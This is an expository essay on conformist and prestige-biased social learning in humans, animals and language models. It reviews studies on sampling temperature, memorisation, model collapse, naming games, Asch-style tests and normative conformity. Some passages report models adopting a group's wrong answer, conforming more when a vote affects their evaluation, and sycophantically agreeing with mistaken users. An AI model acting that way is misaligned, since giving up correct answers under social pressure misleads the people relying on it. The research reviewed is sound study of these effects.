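Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, varied the number of options. Their 74 participants looked at between two and six lines for three seconds, guessed which was longest, saw the other participants' guesses and then guessed again. Theory predicts more conformity when there are more options, because an option with 51% support stands out more among ten than among two. Consistent with this, participants had a 50% chance of choosing a line when 75% of the others had chosen it from two lines, but with six lines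 this took only 35%.

Muthukrishna and colleagues concluded that 97% of participants had some conformist bias in this experiment, and 91% in a second one that used only pairs of lines. These figures probably overstate conformity in the strict sense, because the researchers classified people by how steeply their choices changed with the number of others choosing an option. They also assumed that each person's curve had its midpoint at 50% for two options, although it was 75% in the pooled data. With two lines, someone who saw 80% of the others choose a line had only a 59% chance of switching to it, according to the fitted curve, while an unbiased copier would have an 80% chance. Like Asch's participants, these people had seen the lines and had reason to trust their own eyes. With six options, the bias is clear even by the strict definition.

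The evidence for conformist transmission is weaker outside the laboratory. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to answer a question on a card, and varied the proportion of displayed cards that had drawings rather than writing. Visitors tended to copy what they saw roughly in proportion to how common it was, much as unbiased copiers would.

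### What an adoption curve can prove

Biologists who study wild animals can rarely control what each animal sees, so they often plot the probability of adopting a variant against its frequency and look for an S-shaped curve. Unbiased copying produces a straight diagonal, while conformity produces a curve that runs below the diagonal for minority variants and above it for majority ones.

Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated populations that followed ten different copying rules. Two rules with no conformist bias produced curves that an S shape fitted better than a straight line. Under one, everyone in a population of 100 copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Five people are more likely to agree with one another than 100 are, so whatever most of the five do spreads faster than its share in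 the whole population would suggest. The other gave everyone a preference for one of the two variants.

Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) disputed the second result in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*. Each simulation had begun with the variants about equally common, so the preferred one almost always became more common. Data for A's share above one half therefore came from runs that favoured A, and data for lower shares came from runs that favoured B. Pooling the runs joined two straight lines with different slopes into a roughly S-shaped curve.

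Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, accepted this explanation but answered that some real studies also pool groups and begin with both variants in use. They also noted that Smaldino and colleagues had replicated the result about demonstrators, though it requires a small population and few demonstrators. That result is the more serious problem because small groups with a few influential members are common.

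Language models can also appear conformist for other reasons. If a few large websites supplied most of a model's text on some custom, the model could exaggerate whatever those sites agreed on without responding to how common it was. A model biased toward one custom could also seem conformist wherever that custom was the most popular. To show conformity, a researcher would have to vary each variant's share of the training text and check that the model exaggerates whichever one is in the majority.

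### Sampling temperature as a conformist rule

One part of a language model's operation does follow a conformist rule, and its strength is easy to calculate. When software generates text at a sampling temperature *T*, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that two variants are each a single token and that the model gives them probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. The first then appears with probability:

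*p*′ = *p*^(1/*T*) / [*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)]

At a temperature of 1, sampling leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the more probable variant becomes more probable still, whichever variant it is. At 0.7, a model that has learned that 60% of people eat at noon will write "noon" 64% of the time.

Near an even split, this formula multiplies a variant's lead over 50% by 1/*T*, while Boyd and Richerson's rule multiplies it by 1 + *D*/2. The two factors are equal when *D* = 2(1/*T* − 1), which is about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.7. With these values, the two rules stay within half a percentage point of each other.

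| Model's probability for A | Share of A in text sampled at *T* = 0.7 | Boyd and Richerson's rule with *D* = 0.857 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 70% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

At temperatures below two thirds, the equivalent *D* is greater than 1, so near an even split, sampling amplifies a majority more than people do when they each observe three others and copy the variant that at least two of them use. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of producing the majority variant approaches 1. Sampling is anti-conformist at temperatures above 1. For example, a temperature of 1.5 reduces a 60% majority to 57%.

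If developers trained a new model only on this output, and it learned the shares perfectly, the majority would grow again in the next round. Each round raises the odds of "noon" to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.7, the share rises from 60% to 64%, 70%, 77%, 84% and 92% over five rounds.

The effect also depends on context. In the earlier example with two regions, 90% of northern sentences and 30% of southern ones contain "noon". If the prompt makes the region clear, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes these figures to 96% and 23%. The overall figure only falls from 60% to 59%, but each region becomes more uniform and the gap between them widens. Conformist transmission has the same effect on human groups, and a researcher who looked only at the overall figure would miss it.

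This is a limited kind of conformity. The sampling software produces it, and the model's weights still encode the original 60%. The software also raises a high probability whether it came from a common custom or from the model's bias toward certain content, whereas a human conformist responds specifically to how many people do something.

Temperature also acts on tokens rather than customs, so lowering it can favor a minority custom when the majority custom is described with several different words. Suppose that 40% of sentences about a meal give its time as "evening", 30% as "noon" and 30% as "midday". Most sentences describe midday eating, but "evening" is the most probable word. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers the share of midday eating from 60% to 57%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the text describes everyone as eating in the evening.

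### Why repeated text comes back so often

Language models disproportionately reproduce text that is repeated in their training data, and this effect does not depend on temperature. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often strings of 100 characters occurred in the training text of several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They then had the models generate large amounts of text and looked for the same strings. A string that occurred ten times in training appeared in the generated text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

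A model that matched frequencies would have produced the sequence only ten times as often, not 1,000 times. Sampling at a temperature of one third would turn a 10:1 ratio between two single tokens into 1,000:1, but Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities. The cause must therefore be in what the models learned.

They described the effect as new and left it unexplained. The length of the strings may be part of the reason. A string of 100 characters has roughly 40 tokens, and a model reproduces it only if it gets every token right. A modest advantage at each token would therefore be enough: if a model gives each token a probability of 0.95 in one string and 0.80 in another, the first string comes out almost 1,000 times as often. The advantage doesn't compound in this way when the choice is between two single words, so the finding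 does not imply that a model would exaggerate "noon" over "evening".

It does not show conformity in the strict sense either. A conformist reproduces a common variant more than its share. In an amount of generated text equal to the training data, these models reproduced every training string, even the common ones, less often than it had occurred in training, because nearly all of the output was new. The frequency of rare strings fell by the largest proportion, so the copied strings alone might still look like evidence of conformity. If one string occurs ten times in the training text and another occurs once, the first makes up 91% of their combined occurrences there but 99.9% in the output.

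The shape of the relationship between repetition and copying also depends on how researchers measure copying. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training passage and continued it by always choosing the most probable next token. They counted a passage as memorised if the next 50 tokens were exactly right. The share of memorised passages rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of repetitions grew by a given factor, which is much gentler than a thousandfold jump. The share also rose with the length of the prompt. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so a passage that a model almost never produces unprompted may still be stored in its weights.

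Developers can reduce the effect by removing repeated text before training, though that is also a decision about whose words count more than once.

### Models trained on models

Repeated training on text generated at a temperature of 1 does not tend to favour the majority, but it can still destroy variety. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second copy on text from the first, and repeated this for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. Models first lose rare events, and in the late stage their output has little variety or resemblance to the original data.

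The early stage resembles the chance losses in the neutral model of cultural change. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions eating the main meal at dawn, and a model reproduces this share exactly. A sample of 1,000 generated sentences has a 37% chance of never mentioning the custom, and a model trained only on such a sample could not bring it back. Shares do not change on average, so this is drift rather than conformity. Shumailov and colleagues' experiment probably involved both, because they generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so favours common ones.

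Critics have objected to the assumption that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that the damage stayed limited when the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and proves this for a simple statistical model. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) counts eight definitions of collapse in the research and argues that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions.

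The mealtime example shows why keeping old data helps. One measure of variety is the chance that two sentences picked at random name different mealtimes. If a model learns from only 100 sentences in each round, and all of them are replaced in the next, this chance shrinks by an average of 1% a round, leaving 37% of it after 100 rounds. If the sentences accumulate instead, over 99% of it remains, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data.

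Accumulation is less effective against a low temperature. With equal batches sampled at 0.7, the share of "noon" in the accumulated text rises from 60% to 67% after five rounds, compared with 92% under replacement. The share keeps rising, ever more slowly, because every new batch overrepresents the majority. Developers who add generated text to their training data, as the K2 Team did on a large scale, therefore need to consider how it was sampled as well as whether they kept the original text.

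### Asking a chatbot to choose at random

A finished chatbot can turn a majority into near-unanimity even at a temperature of 1. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six recent models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as 2/3 for J and 1/3 for F, making each choice in a new conversation. When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always picked the more likely letter.

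| Model | Replies with unequal probabilities | Expected choices of the less likely letter | Actual choices, reasoning only | Actual choices, with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,840 | 666 | 0 | 663 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3,840 | 666 | 0 | 667 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3,840 | 666 | 46 | 667 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 960 | 166 | 0 | 179 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 960 | 166 | 6 | 178 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 960 | 166 | 0 | 168 |

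In comparable tasks, people tend to match the probabilities instead, even when always choosing the likelier option would earn them more. The models favored the likelier option, like the forecaster who says "noon" every time because each correct guess scores a point. Foster's results do not establish why, because the experiment used finished models and so cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

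Raising the sampling temperature for the three open models did not bring them to the stated probabilities, so temperature does not explain the mismatch. Reasoning made the mismatch worse, as Nemotron chose the less likely letter only 46 times when it reasoned first, compared with 1,450 times when it answered immediately. When answering immediately, Nemotron chose the first letter named in the instructions 56% of the time even when they gave that letter a probability of 1 in 100, so its immediate answers did not simply favour the likelier option.

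Foster also showed the models their own earlier choices. Some then kept their totals close to the requested proportion instead of making each choice at random. When told to choose a letter with probability 1/3, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Random choices would have produced that count in about 12.

The models were not conforming to anyone, since they were given a probability rather than a number of people. But the failure matters to researchers who use chatbots to simulate a population. If they describe a village where 60% of people eat at noon and ask a model to play one random villager at a time, they may get a village where everyone eats at noon. Foster's models came close to the stated probabilities once they had a random number tool. A researcher could also avoid the problem by assigning each villager a mealtime before writing the prompt.

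## Whether models follow the majority in a prompt

Foster told models the probability of each option, but a prompt can also describe what individual people do. For example, it might describe ten households, six of which eat their main meal at noon. Asking a model to choose a mealtime for a newcomer then tests how it responds to the majority in the prompt.

A researcher can measure an adoption curve by repeating the question with different numbers of households on each side and recording how often the model chooses noon. As with animals, proportional copying gives a straight diagonal, while conformity gives a curve because the model chooses the majority custom more often than its share of households.

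Such curves are easier to interpret than those from wild animals. The researcher knows which demonstrators are in the prompt, so a few hidden ones cannot make unbiased copying look conformist. The model may still favor one option regardless of what the demonstrators chose, so experimenters often use meaningless labels and swap them repeatedly.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured adoption curves in groups of agents, each a copy of the same language model. Half the agents began with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it the opinions of all the others, listed under random names such as "X7v". In the prompt, the researchers described the others as the agent's friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They gave no reason to prefer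 either letter and did not ask the agents to agree.

The researchers summarised the state of a group by its average opinion *m*, which is 1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed this curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Substituting *m* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of agents who support the first option, allows a comparison with unbiased copying. The slope of the curve with respect to *p* is then β at an even split. Unbiased copying has a slope of 1 everywhere, so a model with β above 1 is conformist near an even split.

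| Share of the others who hold A | Unbiased copying | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.9% |

An S shape is therefore not enough to show conformity, because with β at 1 or below the curve still bends but the model never adopts a majority opinion more often than its share. Near an even split, β corresponds to a conformity coefficient *D* of 2(β − 1) in Boyd and Richerson's rule. If β is above 1.5, the model's curve is steeper there than the curve for people who each observe three others and always copy the majority.

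In 20 simulations with 50 agents, groups of Claude 3 Opus and of GPT-4 Turbo always became unanimous in the time allowed, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku and of GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model that the formula did not fit, had a slight tendency to go against the majority when it was small.

For most models, β fell as the group grew. Larger groups also need a higher β to become unanimous quickly. The required value is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents. Llama 3 70B fell below this requirement at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above it even with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All ten models date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly current systems conform.

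When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the most frequent letter in a sequence, it was right at least 95% of the time on sequences with a random mix of letters. An inability to count therefore doesn't explain why it conformed only weakly when the letters were presented as its friends' opinions.

Sampling temperature does not explain the steep curves either. De Marzo and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.2, which should make a curve five times as steep at its midpoint as a temperature of 1 would. Yet when they raised the temperature to 1 for three of the models, the curves barely changed. This may be because a model almost always gives the same answer to the same list, and the curve rises gradually because lists with the same totals differ in other ways, such as the order of the names.

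### Naming games between models

A more recent paper, *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested current models and fitted Boyd and Richerson's formula to their behavior. It used a naming game, in which members of a population repeatedly name the same object until they share a word for it. Each of 24 agents had a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. In each round, a randomly chosen speaker saw its memory and picked one of three meaningless labels, such as "fmhja", and a listener added that label to its own memory. The prompt mentioned no reward for agreeing.

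The agents ran in equal numbers on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each model had its own label, and its agents began with memories full of that label. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the population settled most often on the strongest model's label. With only two models and two labels, Claude Opus 5's label won against Claude Haiku 4.5's in 81% of games. With three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, which is close to chance.

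The researchers attribute the result to how strongly each model exaggerates the majority in its memory. They estimated this strength, *w*, with a formula that, for two labels, is Boyd and Richerson's rule with *w* in place of *D*. The estimate was 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. Among Qwen 3.5 models, it ranged from 0.22 to 2.91. If a model has a *w* of 3.44 and a label fills 60% of its memory, the model outputs that label about 77% of the time.

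These values should not be taken literally at larger majorities, because at a *w* of 3.44 and a majority of 80%, the formula gives a probability of 113%. *w* also comes from the same games it is meant to explain, so it is mainly useful for ranking the models. But queries to 18 models outside the games confirmed that their curves depart from the diagonal in an S shape.

The most conformist model leads because each agent conforms to its own memory, which at first holds only its own model's label. A strongly conformist agent keeps repeating that label after it has heard a few others, whereas a less conformist one starts repeating labels it has just heard. By the time the memories have mixed, the most conformist model's label is usually ahead, and every agent that picks the majority label more often than it appears in memory then helps that label win.

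### When the claim matters

Meaningless labels isolate the effect of how many others chose an option, but most customs and beliefs have content that a model can judge. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked models whether they accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The prompt said how many of ten peers had already accepted it and that the rest had not given an opinion.

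The probability of acceptance rose with the number of peers along an S-shaped curve. The researchers summarised each curve by its threshold, the number of peers needed for a 50% chance of acceptance. For Mistral 7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. For Qwen2.5 3B, the threshold for a plausible forecast was 3 peers if they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Telling the model that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap raised the threshold for 22°C, as one would expect if acceptance depended on how well the forecast fit the model's prior expectations.

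The instructions also had a large effect on the model's behaviour. Qwen never accepted the forecast when told to be highly sceptical, but accepted it after a single endorsement when told to be trusting and socially attuned. Even the standard instructions described "a reasonable person" who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. The S-shaped curve was therefore partly built into the prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about what changes the threshold than about a model's unprompted tendency to conform.

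The curve also cannot be compared directly with Boyd and Richerson's rule. When six peers endorse a forecast and four are silent, no one has endorsed a rival forecast, so the six are not equivalent to a 60% majority against a rival. Both models are small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and were already old when the study appeared.

### Asch's experiment with language models

Several recent studies put language models in the position of Asch's human participants, who had good reason to think the group was wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) nine sets of questions, ranging from comparing lines drawn in text to science exams and logic puzzles. If a model answered a question correctly alone, they repeated the question in a new conversation, after seven scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer.

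The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average. The six models that had solved at least 70% of the questions alone switched 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's participants. The comparison is loose, since the questions were different and Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of others. Neither figure shows conformity by the strict definition, because an unbiased copier who saw seven people give the same answer would always give it too.

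Models switched more often on question sets that were hard for them and for others. Larger models generally switched less, which Soffer and colleagues attribute to larger models solving more of the questions in the first place. When models had to give an explanation before the answer, the average switching rate fell from 13.3% to 6.7%.

The researchers also had some of the participants give the right answer instead of the wrong one. One such ally reduced conformity from 32% to 5.5% in Asch's experiment but made no significant difference to the models' average. The two smallest models followed the wrong answer 28% of the time when all seven participants gave it and 25% when five did. The rate fell to 15% with four and to 4% with three, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. It changed most steeply around an even split, as a conformist's would, but stayed far below the share of participants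 who gave the wrong answer because the models also had their own knowledge.

Labeling the participants by group also changed how often models adopted the wrong answer. The next table compares prompts that placed all seven participants in the model's own group with prompts that placed them in another. Without labels, the rates were 13.3% when models answered immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first.

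| Groups named in the prompt | Own group, immediate answer | Other group, immediate answer | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

When models answered immediately, they followed participants labelled as AI assistants more often than unlabelled participants. The rate for participants labelled as human did not differ significantly from the rate for unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human.

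Newer commercial models also shift towards a group's answer, but only if they could accept it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". It then chose among four words, either alone or after 1 to 10 other participants had all chosen a word that it picked less often.

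Ten participants raised the probability that a model would choose the group's word by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written that word itself, with increases ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For such words, a single participant raised the probability by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten added little. With ten participants, the average increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that kept most of the sentence's meaning, and zero for one that changed the meaning a great deal.

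The effect of capability varied across these experiments, so a single conformity score for each model would hide differences between tasks. Larger models tended to exaggerate the majority more in the naming game, where no answer was right, and to resist it more on questions they could solve. In social scenarios covering areas such as work and education, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 64% for GPT-4o mini, 92% for Llama 3.3 70B and 79% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, listed from the weakest model to the strongest.

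### Following to be right and following to fit in

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people go along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence about what is correct. Under normative influence, they want to be accepted or to avoid conflict, and may publicly give an answer they privately reject.

To separate the two in language models, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question without a right answer, such as whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. The model then voted, 120 times in each condition. The researchers changed one fact at a time:

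- whether colleagues would see how the model had voted
- whether the vote would affect a later evaluation of the model
- whether the group would keep working together
- whether the colleagues had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting

Only the last of these changes makes the colleagues better judges of the fruit, and it increased conformity in five of the six models. But four models also conformed more when the vote was public than when it was anonymous, and five conformed more when the vote would affect their evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public vote alone but responded strongly to the prospect of evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the changes.

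A public vote gives the model no new information about fruit, so these shifts cannot come from better reasoning about which fruit to display. The experiment shows that normative cues affect the output, but it does not establish that the model has a human desire for approval. Much writing about meetings and elections describes how people behave when others are watching, and a model trained on such text may reproduce that behaviour when a prompt sets up the same scene.

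### Whether a majority is simply evidence

A model that follows a majority may be making a sensible inference. Suppose ten peers choose independently between two answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the model starts with no preference. If six choose A and four choose B, each extra vote for A multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The two extra votes make the odds 2.25 to 1, which gives A a 69% chance of being right. A model that chose A with this probability would choose it more often than the peers did (60%), even without a bias toward majorities.

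In fact, inference of this kind produces exactly the curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted. If *N* independent peers are each right with probability *r*, then:

β = (*N*/2) ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)]

If a model treated its peers' opinions as independent evidence, β would be about 2 for ten peers who are each right 60% of the time and about 10 for 50 such peers, because a majority of the same percentage is stronger evidence in a larger group. In most of the models, β instead fell as the group grew. The choice between the letters "k" and "z" also had no right answer, so the agents' opinions could not be evidence of one. Inference from independent evidence therefore does not explain these results well, though a model might apply a habit of trusting majorities where it is not justified.

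Other results fit the inferential account better. Models relied on a group more when questions were hard, gave more weight to meteorologists than to people who spread rumours, and ignored a group that chose a word with the wrong meaning. This is reasonable if both one's own judgement and other people's can be wrong.

The colour labels are harder to explain in this way. Nothing suggests that members of Group Green are worse at science, yet models followed them only a quarter as often as they followed members of their own group, Group Blue. Models also followed an incorrect majority from their own group more often when one member of the other group gave the right answer, even though an additional vote for the right answer should not make the wrong one more attractive. Averaged over the three kinds of label, the rate rose from 16.7% to 21.4%.

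*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three language-model agents on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents' answers moved more strongly towards those of their peers than people's did, whereas the models in the Asch-type test conformed less than Asch's participants. Groups gained when an agent followed a majority whose answer was better than its own and lost when the majority's answer was worse. When only one of the three agents began with the right solution, the group's average score ended below that agent's initial score in about half the discussions.

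In dual-inheritance theory, following the majority can still be a bias when the learner has a good reason for it, because the definition of conformity does not specify whether the learner reasons about the evidence or follows a fixed habit. The reason still matters for predicting behaviour, because a model that weighs evidence should stop following a majority once it learns that the members all copied one source.

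### Before and after post-training

Nearly all these experiments tested finished assistants, so the conformity may come from post-training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue that it does. They link conformity to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and trace sycophancy to training on human feedback. Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to one authoritative user also gave in more often to three agreeing agents. In three open models, the two kinds of pressure changed internal activations in similar directions.

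However, a shared mechanism could date from pretraining. Soffer and colleagues also doubt that sycophancy explains their results, and think a more likely source is the training text, which contains many accounts of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders. Human raters reward answers that please the user, but the peers in a prompt are third parties, and a wish to please the user would not explain why models agree less with Group Green than with unlabelled strangers.

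Comparisons between pretrained and post-trained models suggest that both stages of training contribute to models following the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how a wrong answer stated in the prompt affects Llama 3.1 8B. The components that carry the stated answer forward were already active in the pretrained model, but post-training more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the study's scale. Post-training left the retrieval of the model's own answer almost unchanged. The study tested a single assertion rather than a majority.

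*The One-Word Census* (2026) measured a different kind of agreement by comparing the one-word answers that 105 models gave to the same questions. No model was shown another's answers, so none was following a majority. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training for OLMo 3.1 32B, raised the share of its answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%. But the base models tested already ranked that answer first among about six candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Post-training concentrated the models' output on answers that pretraining had already made likely.

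The effect of post-training also varies between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that when a cultural norm conflicted with a personal preference, post-training moved the Llama model towards allowing the preference but moved the DeepSeek and Mistral models towards following the norm.

None of these comparisons traces a full adoption curve for the same model before and after post-training. The naming game would suit such a test because even a pretrained model can continue a list of labels. If the list is in random order and 60% of it is one label, giving that label a probability of about 60% minimises the training loss. A pretrained model that had learned to match frequencies should therefore have a curve near the diagonal, where a label's probability equals its share of the list. If the pretrained model's curve were already as steep as those of post-trained assistants, post-training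 could not be the main cause of the steepness.

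## Prestige bias and the weight given to sources

Prestige-biased learners give more weight to people whom others respect or attend to, whereas conformist learners give everyone they observe the same weight. Under prestige bias, a few admired individuals can therefore change what a whole population does. Language models also respond to who is speaking. For example, it took far fewer meteorologists than rumour-spreaders to get Qwen2.5 3B to accept a forecast. A model could similarly absorb some authors' claims more readily than others' during training. But a learner who favours certain sources may be responding to their accuracy, which the theory of prestige bias distinguishes from prestige.

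### Why other people's deference is informative

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the theory in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argue that natural selection favoured people who could rank potential demonstrators and copy the most successful ones. Good demonstrators are in demand, so learners offer them praise, help or freedom from some social duties in return for access. A newcomer who cannot yet judge skill can see who receives these benefits and copy that person.

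This shortcut is most useful when skill is hard to see. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the research that followed, gives the example of hunting large animals scattered over a wide area. The catch depends partly on luck, so an onlooker would need to follow many hunts to find out who is good at it, which the hunter's neighbours have already done.

People also defer to those who threaten to harm them. Henrich and Gil-White call this route to high rank "dominance", and they think humans share it with other primates. People defer to prestigious individuals voluntarily, and only this kind of deference helps a learner choose whom to copy, because a dominant person may have no useful knowledge or skill.

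Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, distinguish prestige bias from two more direct ways of choosing whom to learn from. A learner with a skill bias watches people work and judges their competence. A learner with a success bias looks at what people have gained from their work, such as wealth or large yams. A learner with a prestige bias looks at how other learners behave towards a person.

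Jiménez and Mesoudi call such behaviour by other learners "second-order cues". "First-order cues" belong to the demonstrator, such as age, confidence, a suit or a job title. They can be easier to fake, and they depend on the group, since a suit earns little respect among punks. In experiments with language models, a label such as "professor" or "government agency" is a first-order cue, while a follower count is a second-order one.

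The theory also predicts that people will copy prestigious individuals in domains unrelated to their success. A hunter may succeed because of his bow, his tracking, his sleep or a diet that keeps his eyesight sharp, and a learner can't easily tell which of these matter. Copying everything he does is reasonable if it captures the habits that help, even though the learner may also pick up useless ones, such as carrying a charm. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that prestige may also extend across domains because general traits such as intelligence and perseverance can make someone good at several things.

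They also raise the difficulty that if many people defer to the same hunter, each has little chance of learning from him, and deferring may not be worthwhile. This is a problem for the explanation of why people defer, but an onlooker who does not defer could still use other people's deference as information.

### Tests on children and adults

Chudek and colleagues showed 23 children aged three and four videos of two adults. In one clip, two bystanders stood between the adults and spent ten seconds watching only one of them. In later clips without bystanders, the adults made opposite choices, for example playing with a toy using balls or blocks, or drinking blue or yellow water. The children then chose between the same options. The odds that they copied an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. This corresponds to choosing the watched adult's option about 61%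 of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The effect did not appear when children chose between the adults' names for an unfamiliar object, although 23 choices are too few to rule out a modest effect. A second study, with 48 children, tested whether the effect spills over from one domain to another. Some children saw bystanders watch one adult draw and build things, while others saw them watch her eat and drink. Children followed the watched adult about 69% of the time in the domain where she had been watched and 52% of the time in the other, which is no better than chance. This contradicts the prediction that prestige spills over, at least for small children and these two domains. When asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 children named one of the adults, and 12 of those were right, so the bias does not seem to require conscious recall.

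Adults can be more selective about prestige itself. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) had 269 people answer 100 quiz questions online in groups of up to ten. On each question, participants could answer for themselves or copy someone in their group. During the first 40 questions, those who chose to copy saw either the others' scores or, in a control condition, only random ID numbers. For the remaining 60, they could look up how often each person had been copied earlier.

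Participants preferred seeing these copying counts to seeing random ID numbers when earlier copiers had seen scores, but not when those copiers had seen only ID numbers. They also did not prefer the counts when they could see scores instead. The theory predicts both results, because popularity doesn't indicate skill when the copiers know nothing about skill, and the counts are unnecessary when people can see skill directly from scores.

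In an earlier experiment by Atkisson and others in 2012, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had supposedly spent looking at each person's design. They relied on these viewing times about as much as on scores, even though the times were invented and unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that participants may have got used to relying on the viewing times, because scores appeared only in the last of three rounds.

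Their review also includes several null results. When adults demonstrated how to open a puzzle box, children aged two to seven copied the irrelevant steps equally often whether or not bystanders had watched the demonstrator. In another study, readers liked quotations no better when they were attributed to a famous person, such as Vincent van Gogh, than to an invented one, such as Winston Perkins. In a third, being told that portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York made art experts like them more but had little effect on laypeople.

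Prestigious people are not always the most skilled. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with better reputations scored higher on tests of archery, bow-pulling strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not on tests of eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found no link between knowledge of medicinal plants and being named an important man. Another found that good hunters were respected but had no more influence over village disputes than others, while schooling and fluent Spanish did bring influence. Respect may therefore reflect skills that used to matter more.

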